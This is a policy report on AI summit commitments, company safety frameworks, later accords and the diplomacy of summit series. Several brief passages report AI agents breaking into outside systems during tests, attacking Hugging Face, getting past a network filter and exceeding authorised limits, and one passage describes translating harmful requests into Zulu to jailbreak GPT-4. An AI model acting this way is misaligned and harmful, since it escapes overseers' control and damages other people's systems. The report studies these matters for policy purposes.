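Switzerland could use the nuclear summits' method in Geneva without needing everyone to agree on a text. It could ask each government to bring one pledge that others can check, such as publishing its test methods or reporting serious incidents within a set number of days, and to say at the 2028 summit whether it had kept that pledge. Willing governments could make joint pledges on thresholds even if the United States or China stayed out. The nuclear record is encouraging for such steps, which require governments to give up fairly little. It is much less encouraging for limits on frontier AI, because the countries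 with the most valuable nuclear material mostly kept it.

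## Do AI companies keep summit promises?

Governments often need money from parliament or help from another country to keep a summit promise. An AI company can test its own model or delay a release without either, so it should find such promises easier to keep. It can also abandon them more easily, because nobody outside the company has to agree.

The early signs were poor. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not given it pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A month later, the hosts of the Seoul summit asked companies for more specific commitments.

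### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named Amazon, Google, Samsung, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

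The companies made four main promises about dangerous models:

- to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it;
- to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all;
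- to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit.

The companies also promised to give staff clear responsibility for this work and to tell the public how it was going, except where that would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model is stronger than anything governments have accepted at an AI summit. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose a company estimates that a model without safeguards would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly biological attack each year. Safeguards that stop 95% of such misuse would cut this to 1 in 20,000, while safeguards that stop 80% would cut it to 1 in 5,000. If the company has promised to keep the risk at or below 1 in 10,000, outsiders can see that the weaker safeguards are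 not enough, but if it has promised only "adequate" safeguards, it can defend either set.

### Who published, and what was missing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), released the month after the Paris summit, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. One of the ten, Elon Musk's xAI, had issued only a draft by the deadline. xAI promised a final version within three months but took six months to release it.

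On METR's list, nine companies have published a framework, one has a draft and six have no framework. The method that Toronto researchers use to score governments would give them 59% as a group, well below the G7's 80% for its 2025 promises. The comparison is rough and a little unfair to the companies, since governments often get credit for a seminar or a speech, which takes less work than publishing a framework.

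The frameworks themselves were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. Hardly any had quantified the risk they would tolerate, named a capability that would make them pause development, or set out a systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

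The reviewers work at SaferAI, a French organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they chose demanding criteria. But two of the three gaps they found concern promises the companies made in Seoul. A framework that does not say when the company would stop lacks its most important part.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025, so companies kept working on these documents after the Paris summit. The report also found little evidence of how well their safeguards work in practice. Reviewers can read a company's framework, but they mostly have to trust the company's account of whether it complied.

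### One promise over time

In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The company promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, and to resume only once it had improved them. At the Seoul summit the following May, Anthropic and fifteen other companies accepted a similar principle.

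Anthropic's policy had some effect. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards that the policy reserved for such models. The safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, but Anthropic did not have to hold back the release.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for future safeguards and regular risk reports.

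Anthropic's new version is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. Companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. OpenAI also wanted such an exception, writing in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies feared that a less careful rival would gain if they paused alone. The Seoul commitments were supposed to ease that fear, but the signatories never agreed on a common threshold or a way to check on each other, so no company could be confident that its rivals would stop too.

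Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February, three days after the New Delhi summit ended. If Anthropic had published it a month earlier, governments could have asked about it in person at the summit, although there was no session for reviewing companies' Seoul promises.

### Pauses that no summit required

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after it gave up the general pledge. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

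OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a network filter, and OpenAI paused again. It also shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

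These are the clearest cases of leading companies slowing down for safety, and no summit text required any of them. Anthropic's actions were hard to predict from its written pledge. It weakened the pledge in February, when the danger was still mostly a forecast, but in August it paused when it had an incident to investigate.

But the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work, and each company decided when to start again. Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop, because a developer that does not understand why its agents escaped may damage its own systems or end up in court. A developer has much less reason to hold back a model that works well for its customers but gives dangerous help to a few of them, which is the case the Seoul thresholds were meant to cover.

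### New Delhi, Washington and Paris

Companies have made three more sets of promises since February 2026, one of them at the AI summit in New Delhi. There they promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and local settings, but neither promise limits what a company may release.

Testing in more languages has some value for safety. Yong, Menghini and Bach found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that harmful requests translated into Zulu got past GPT-4's safeguards about half the time, while the same requests in English almost never did. A government in southern Africa could therefore learn something useful from the promised tests if the companies included harmful requests and published the results.

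#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, they are to hire the auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce how they will check that models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and the board committees "will aim" to meet to review compliance with the accord.

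These promises are easier to check than most summit commitments. By the new year, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, but financial auditors follow standards that the companies they audit didn't write. The AI companies are writing their own minimum standards, and have given themselves a month longer to do that than to hire auditors. The White House statement also did not commit them to publishing the auditors' findings.

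#### The Paris Call

Published lists of who signed the Paris Call of 9 November do not match. The figure of seven in early reports counted the companies whose executives took part in the meeting, according to the French presidency's communiqué as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada listed ten companies and six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The call is open to new endorsers, so the three governments may have joined after the Canadian list went up. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are also the nine whose leaders attended, so someone may have confused attendance with endorsement.

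The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already allows some outside testing can carry on as before. They also promised to be able to shut a model down, even during training or while only their own staff are using it. The Seoul commitments had already covered risks during training, but it was sensible to ask for a working off switch after agents escaped from tests over the summer.

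The call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but the developers did not repeat the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold. Their promise to have a switch is weaker than a promise to use it at a stated point. According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the call as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. However, companies had done much the same in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

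Companies and governments agreed to publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format and in a shared public collection. They also want to classify incidents the same way and warn each other quickly about serious ones. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised that their laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad.

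The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the strength of that promise depends on those standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

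The newer promises also cover different companies.

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Yes | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
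| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Only the Seoul commitments include all ten, and they also include Chinese companies, so the later texts are poor replacements even where their terms are more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but Stanciuc reported that the United States did not sign.

### What the Seoul deadline produced

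Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. All three would probably have had frameworks without the commitments, although expectations around the summits may have influenced Google's timing.

The deadline is a more plausible cause of the later frameworks. Meta published its first on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which released a draft, followed by the opening day. The shared deadline is the most likely reason these companies finished the same kind of document within about a week. Some of them might have published eventually without it, but there is no obvious commercial reason for all of them to have chosen that week.

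Fear of regulation probably influenced whether companies published safety frameworks and what they put in them. The EU's AI Act had become law in 2024, and officials were drafting a code to explain its rules for the most capable models. California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety protocols that summer, though the governor vetoed it. A company that expected to need a framework anyway lost little by publishing one early, and could hope to persuade lawmakers that voluntary measures were enough.

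Competition seems to have encouraged companies to publish safety frameworks but discouraged them from including firm limits. Once Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks, a rival without one could look careless to a bank or hospital choosing a supplier. But competition also led Anthropic and OpenAI to add exceptions to their promises.

A summit deadline can push companies that are already half willing to write a safety framework into writing one. It does much less to improve the framework's quality, because the hosts in Paris had no minimum standard to apply and little interest in applying one. The six companies without frameworks on METR's list also faced no penalty from the summit.

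### From promises to law

When the companies signed the commitments in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. The EU and California have since made several of the commitments legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Most of the leading companies have signed the EU's code of practice. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, as short as two days when a model disrupts critical infrastructure. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models. Mistral had no framework on METR's list after the Paris summit deadline,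 but it committed to writing one when it signed the code in July 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about their compliance. They usually have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

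| Promise in Seoul | EU code of practice | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Required for signatories, before release and afterwards | Developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks |
| Set thresholds | Companies set criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can question | Companies set and publish their own thresholds |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Signatories must not go ahead until the risk is acceptable | No general duty to stop |
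| Publish a framework | Sent to the AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Published, apart from trade secrets and security details |

The Seoul commitments helped lawmakers regulate AI companies, since lawmakers could require companies to do what they said they were already doing, and a company that had published a safety framework could hardly call the requirement impossible. But the idea predates the summit. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 already required a written safety protocol when it was introduced, three months before Seoul.

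President Macron is trying to repeat the process with AI for children. Alongside the Paris Call, he announced a charter under which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would accept independent checks before children use their models. He plans to follow it with European regulation and called this the start of rules for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

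The EU's law is considerably stronger than California's. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. California also lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could abandon a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking that law. In the EU, a signatory that loosened its criteria would have to justify the change to the AI Office, which can ask for more information, order the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market.

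## Can a summit series survive a failed summit?

European officials can enforce the AI Act whatever happens in Geneva, but most other summit promises still depend on the participants meeting again. A summit can go badly enough to put the next one in doubt. Leaders have disowned a text within hours of agreeing to it, suspended a member, and stayed home to snub a host. Most of these series continued, but they usually had to give something up.

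### When leaders disown a text or cannot write one

At the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018, all seven leaders accepted a communiqué. President Trump left early, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau then criticised American steel tariffs at a press conference. From his plane, Trump called Trudeau dishonest and told American officials not to endorse the communiqué.

Ministers and officials kept working together after the summit. That December, Canada hosted a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, where it and France set out plans for an expert group that became the Global Partnership on AI. The Trump administration at first stayed out, fearing that the group would burden companies, but joined in May 2020, about two years after disowning the leaders' text.

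The leaders took longer, and did not agree on another full communiqué until June 2021, three years after Charlevoix, when the United States had a new president. President Macron gave up on a general communiqué before the 2019 summit in Biarritz, which produced a single page. The United States hosted in 2020. The leaders issued a statement on the pandemic after a video call that March, but the United States skipped the final summit, as Hammond recalls in *US G20 diplomacy gears up amid global concerns*.

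In November 2018, five months after Charlevoix, the leaders of APEC, a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, met in Port Moresby. They failed to agree on a declaration for the first time since their meetings began in 1993. The United States wanted to criticise unfair trade practices, and China took the wording as an attack. Papua New Guinea, the host, published a chair's statement instead.

In 2019, APEC's officials, who have a permanent secretariat in Singapore, adopted plans on marine litter, illegal fishing and women's place in the economy. Chile cancelled that year's leaders' meeting because of protests at home, so the leaders issued their next declaration in November 2020, two years after Port Moresby. It called for free, open and fair trade in terms general enough for both Washington and Beijing to accept.

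### When members shut each other out

Russia was due to host the G8 in Sochi in June 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea in March, the other seven leaders met in The Hague during a Nuclear Security Summit and suspended it from the group. Ten weeks later they held their own summit in Brussels and issued a full declaration. They recovered quickly because, on most subjects, the seven already agreed more with each other than with Russia. The Global Partnership, which the G8 had set up in 2002 largely to secure weapons materials in Russia, continued its work in other countries.

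The G7 leaders gave up a regular private meeting with the Russian president and had to deal with Russia elsewhere. Russian diplomats, for example, helped to negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in a group set up for that purpose. In 2017 Russia said that it had left the G8 for good.

Russia kept its place in the G20. Australia, the 2014 host, had suggested that President Putin might not be welcome in Brisbane. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that "no one Member State can unilaterally determine" the G20's "nature and character", and Putin attended. In 2025, South Africa needed the same argument to defend its own place in the group.

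#### The United States and South Africa

The US quarrel with South Africa's G20 presidency began in early 2025, when the secretary of state and treasury secretary both missed ministerial meetings there. Stremlau (2025), in *Could SA lead a move to bypass the US presidency of the G20 in 2026?*, wrote that some delegates had reportedly discussed finding other hosts for 2026, but the members left the rotation as it was.

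The United States then stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November. According to TRT World's *What's behind Trump's fight with South Africa?*, the leaders who came adopted a declaration on the first day, although Argentina, whose president is a close ally of Trump, withdrew at the last minute. The declaration treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive development, and the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that Washington risked being left out of a growing consensus.

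Days later, Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit. According to TRT World's *Trump bars South Africa from 2026 G20 summit in Miami*, he cited the alleged persecution of white farmers, which South Africa denies, and President Cyril Ramaphosa's refusal to hand over the G20 presidency in the customary ceremony.

South Africa decided to wait out its exclusion from the G20. A presidential spokesman said that it would take "a commercial break" until Britain took over, according to Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban*. Ramaphosa did not ask anyone else to boycott the meetings, and nobody did. Germany's foreign minister told his South African counterpart that the country was indispensable to the G20, but that Germany would still go to Miami, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. The African Union condemned the exclusion but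 is also due to attend. The American list of 19 states includes Poland but not South Africa, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*.

The G20's work below leader level continued on a much smaller scale. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them for ministers, according to allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* The American calendar lists five ministerial meetings. American negotiators had pressed to remove poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the leaders' draft, according to two delegates cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Hammond writes that the finance ministers' meeting in April ended without a joint statement, partly because Russia complained that its officials could not get visas.

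The G20 could still act when the host wanted it to. Ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles in September 2026, just over nine months after the Johannesburg summit. In the same month, donors at a wider meeting convened by Washington put up $2.9 billion in cash and supplies to fight Ebola, according to Mereja.

The seven leaders in The Hague had suspended Russia together, whereas a single host excluded South Africa for a year. The G20 has no charter that could have prevented this. A commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng argued similarly that the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whom Washington also left out, had attended by custom, which any host can change. The next host can also restore the custom.

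### When the method or the sponsor fails

More than a hundred leaders attended the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, which was meant to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol and its binding emission limits for rich countries. In the last hours, about two dozen countries wrote a short accord, but several governments that had not taken part refused to adopt it, so the conference only "took note" of it.

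The climate secretariat in Bonn and the negotiating groups had a full programme of meetings for the year after the Copenhagen summit. In Cancún in December 2010, governments adopted much of the Copenhagen accord, including its goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Bolivia objected, but the Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto. Five years later, in Paris, governments concluded a treaty that worked quite differently from the Kyoto Protocol. Each government sets its own target, and the treaty obliges it to submit a new one every five years and report on its progress.

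This method let nearly every country join, but governments gave up negotiated limits on each other's emissions. They acknowledged this drawback in the decision they adopted in Paris, estimating that the first round of pledges would leave the world emitting 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, when staying below 2°C required about 40 billion.

The Summit for Democracy depended much more on one government. President Biden launched it by video in December 2021 with about a hundred other governments. The United States co-hosted the second with four partners in 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in March 2024. No government volunteered to host a fourth, and the series lost its main sponsor when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

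Some of the Summit for Democracy's work outlived the series. At the 2023 summit, eleven governments promised to limit the misuse of commercial spyware, and six more joined them in Seoul. A separate process led by Britain and France produced a code of practice on the same subject in April 2025. But leaders no longer had a summit at which to announce pledges on elections, corruption and press freedom in front of each other.

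### What the six cases allow

| Case | What broke | What went on below the leaders | Next substantive agreement | What the participants gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Charlevoix, 2018 | The US president disowned an agreed communiqué | Ministers' meetings and work on AI | A single page after 14 months; a full communiqué after three years | General communiqués in 2019 and 2020 |
| APEC, Port Moresby, 2018 | The United States and China could not agree on trade | Officials' plans on fishing, marine litter and women | Two years | Pointed wording on unfair trade |
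| G8, 2014 | Seven members suspended Russia | Most existing work, without Russia | Ten weeks | Regular talks with Russia's president |
| G20, 2025–26 | The United States boycotted the host, then excluded it | Far fewer meetings, on a narrower agenda | Just over nine months, among ministers; no leaders' text yet | South Africa's seat for a year and much of the development agenda |
| UN climate talks, Copenhagen, 2009 | A negotiated successor to Kyoto collapsed | The secretariat and negotiating groups | One year; a new treaty after six | Negotiated limits for each country |
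| Summit for Democracy, after 2024 | The main sponsor lost interest | Cooperation on spyware | None | The series itself |

Only the Summit for Democracy stopped meeting. These six cases don't give a reliable survival rate, because the G7 appears twice and well-known failures tend to happen in old and important series. Several short-lived series have probably ended without anyone writing about them.

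The recovery times are also hard to compare. An American election came before the G7's 2021 communiqué, and the pandemic forced APEC's leaders to meet by video but gave them an obvious subject. The cases do show that officials can keep working after a bad leaders' meeting, and that the next agreement may come from ministers rather than leaders. They don't show that a permanent secretariat is necessary, since the G7 and G20 have none. Members of the series that continued also expected to deal with each other again. This expectation was weaker at the Summit for Democracy, because Washington set both its guest list and its purpose.

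### Survival is easier than coordination

A summit series survives if the participants hold the next meeting, and it coordinates policy if they then do something together that they would not have done separately. A series can do one without the other. The Nuclear Security Summits ended on schedule after governments had removed a good deal of dangerous material, while other series have kept meeting with little to agree on.

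On 30 October 2019 Chile cancelled two summits it was due to host, APEC's leaders' meeting and the UN climate conference. APEC's leaders did not meet that year, but Spain offered Madrid for the climate conference, which opened on its original date of 2 December. The climate treaty calls for a conference every year, so the parties had a strong reason to find another venue. APEC also had less time to find one, since its meeting was less than three weeks away and the climate conference was almost five weeks away. Although the climate conference went ahead, governments there failed to agree on rules for trading carbon credits, one of the main tasks they had come to finish.

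A series that relies on governments volunteering to host can also survive while losing its purpose. Suppose five governments might host each summit, and each has an even chance of offering. The probability that at least one offers is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, so the probability of finding a host four times in a row is about 88%. If each host has an even chance of putting safety first, the probability that four in a row do so is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. These figures are only an illustration, because real hosts influence each other, but it is much easier to keep finding hosts than to find a succession of hosts with the same priorities.

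### How the AI summits got past Paris

The refusals in Paris were a milder failure than most of the six. The United States and Britain rejected one text, but neither left the series or tried to exclude anyone. India had agreed to host the next summit by the time the Paris meeting ended. Governments had lined up hosts early from the start. At Bletchley Park, they agreed to meet again in South Korea and France, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance in favor of humanity*.

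The hosts had their own reasons to continue the series. France hoped for investment, and India was campaigning for wider access to AI. The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report did not depend on the summit texts, so governments could disagree in Paris without stopping this technical work.

The motives that led new countries to host the summits also changed what the summits discussed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the purpose was to agree on the risks, up to and including complete loss of control of AI, and to test new models before release. He added that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers. In New Delhi, India got the United States, Britain and China to agree on a common text again, but only by leaving out the risks Sunak had wanted them to discuss.

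The loss had begun in Paris. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the Paris statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. A year passed between the refusals and a declaration that all three powers endorsed. Governments in the series last adopted a text on severe risks in May 2024, more than thirty months ago.

The AI series looks more like the Summit for Democracy than the G7 in design, because the host chooses the guests and there is no secretariat or standing group of sherpas. But six governments have hosted or agreed to host the AI summits, which is an important advantage. The series continued through changes of government in Britain and the United States because neither country was indispensable as a sponsor.

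Standing sherpas are the missing support that would probably help most with safety. Like the small permanent team that Velasco and colleagues proposed, they could keep asking about the Seoul thresholds whatever the host's theme. Fixed membership would help less than it seems, as South Africa has found. Another possible repair would be to follow the Paris climate treaty, under which countries set their own targets and report on them regularly. Companies agreed in Seoul to set their own limits, but nobody arranged regular reports. Geneva's organisers could add such reports to the programme without reopening the commitments.

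### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, wants G20 members to agree on AI safety when he hosts them in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. This would bring the subject of the Bletchley Park summit to a group that has a fixed membership, sherpas and an annual summit.

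He announced the plan in New York in September. Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China allowed it to be an "honest broker", he told reporters, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. At the UN he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and told a parliamentary committee that it should rest on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out:

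- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Human control is the most important of these commitments and the hardest to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments could promise human control in Manchester without anyone knowing how to test whether a future model would stay under it. A commitment on incident reporting is much easier to verify. Ministers could agree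 on what counts as a serious incident and how many hours a company has to report it, and anyone could later compare national laws with that agreement.

#### The model of 2008

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that Burnham takes his method from the financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles for each country to carry out itself. Four such groups, each led by one rich and one emerging economy, reported between the Washington summit of November 2008 and the London summit the following April. In London, Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, had the leaders create the Financial Stability Board.

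The comparison is useful on procedure. Specialists did most of the work, emerging economies shared the chair, and governments kept responsibility for their own laws. The network of AI safety institutes could do what central bankers and regulators did then. Britain's institute, which already coordinates the network, is due to publish draft international standards before the Miami summit, so the other members will have something specific to discuss from the beginning.

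The comparison is weaker politically. By late 2008 banks had failed, most G20 economies were shrinking or slowing sharply, and no government could gain much from letting the crisis continue. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were serious, but they have not made the American and Chinese governments want the same thing. Each still hopes to benefit from a lead in AI.

#### Washington's objections

The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Burnham's warning alongside Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham also cannot count on the United States to stay silent, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States will still be in its troika in 2027.

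Britain also depends on American companies for the models its institute tests. In September, the Armenian site Mitk published a report that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American testers had ruled out a threat to American systems. The report is a translation that does not name the original outlet, so it needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Washington can delay the independent checks that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt.

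The two governments do cooperate on some AI risks. On the same trip to New York, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure from AI-related threats. An agreement on cyberattacks might therefore be possible even if an agreement on the pace of AI development is not.

#### A compact for everyone or for some

Burnham could aim for a text that all members accept, and he could build on earlier G20 work. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, found that G20 documents had taken a cooperative approach to AI for nine years under very different hosts. But the G20 already has general principles, and Britain would have to present any new safety rules as filling the gaps in existing law that the Carolina Principles mention.

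The alternative is an agreement among willing countries. The headline of Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", although the article also says that London has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions. A smaller agreement could be more demanding, but it would look much like the Paris Call, which Britain joined in November, and the Nordic call of September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted Britain's absence from the Nordic text and urged it to lead countries of its own size.

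The earlier failures suggest keeping every member involved while letting a smaller group do more. After the Copenhagen climate summit, governments kept every country involved by letting each choose its own target. Burnham could ask all G20 members to accept common definitions and incident reporting, and let a smaller group add independent testing. If the United States blocked even the common definitions and reporting, Britain could still publish a chair's statement, as Papua New Guinea did in 2018, but it would commit only Britain.

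Britain is asking other governments to promise independent checks that its own law does not yet require of British developers. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that might clash with a later G20 standard, but it weakens Burnham's case because other governments can ask why they should promise what Britain does not require. He could take the smaller step of introducing a legal duty to report serious incidents, which his AI minister said in the autumn the government was considering.

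#### Who will be in the room

South Africa expects to return under the British presidency, and the African Union says it will work with Britain to prevent another exclusion. If Burnham invites South Africa back, the G20 will have lost a founding member for only one year. He would also regain a supporter, since South Africa signed the Nordic call for control of frontier AI. Washington may object, but it would have a weak case against Britain choosing to invite a member, since it left one out when it was host in 2026.

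Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait until November 2027 for action, The Straits Times reported. The Geneva summit in June would be a natural place to test the draft standards with companies and with countries outside the G20. South Korea, which ran the Seoul AI summit with Britain, is due to follow it as G20 host in 2028. If Manchester produces only a promise to keep working on severe risks, the next host will at least be familiar with the subject.

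## Can the United States and China coordinate while they compete?

The United States and China can each block a G20 text on AI safety, and their companies build most of the leading models. The two governments have discussed AI directly since 2023, and in 2026 their presidents met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. A deal between them needs no other country's approval, but they also compete harder over AI than any other pair of countries.

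### What each government wants

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's technical lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, citing Reuters.

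The United States protects that lead partly by controlling chips. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia AI chip that China can buy, and only under licence. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department announced limits on China's remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* said the aim was to stop China from training frontier models. The rules could matter a good deal. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

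China wants access to computing power, or enough time to replace American chips with its own. It also wants calm, since President Xi Jinping faces a major party congress in 2027. Its commerce ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on China's export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers need.

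Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage. American officials would probably accept that description. Under such an arrangement, China would help make the competition safer while agreeing to remain behind the United States.

The two governments want to prevent some of the same dangers. Neither gains if criminals use a model to shut down hospitals or if terrorists use one to make a pathogen. AI agents that escape a company's control could damage either country. Both governments also have reason to fear that one of them will mistake an accident for an attack. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together" (*Is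 the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

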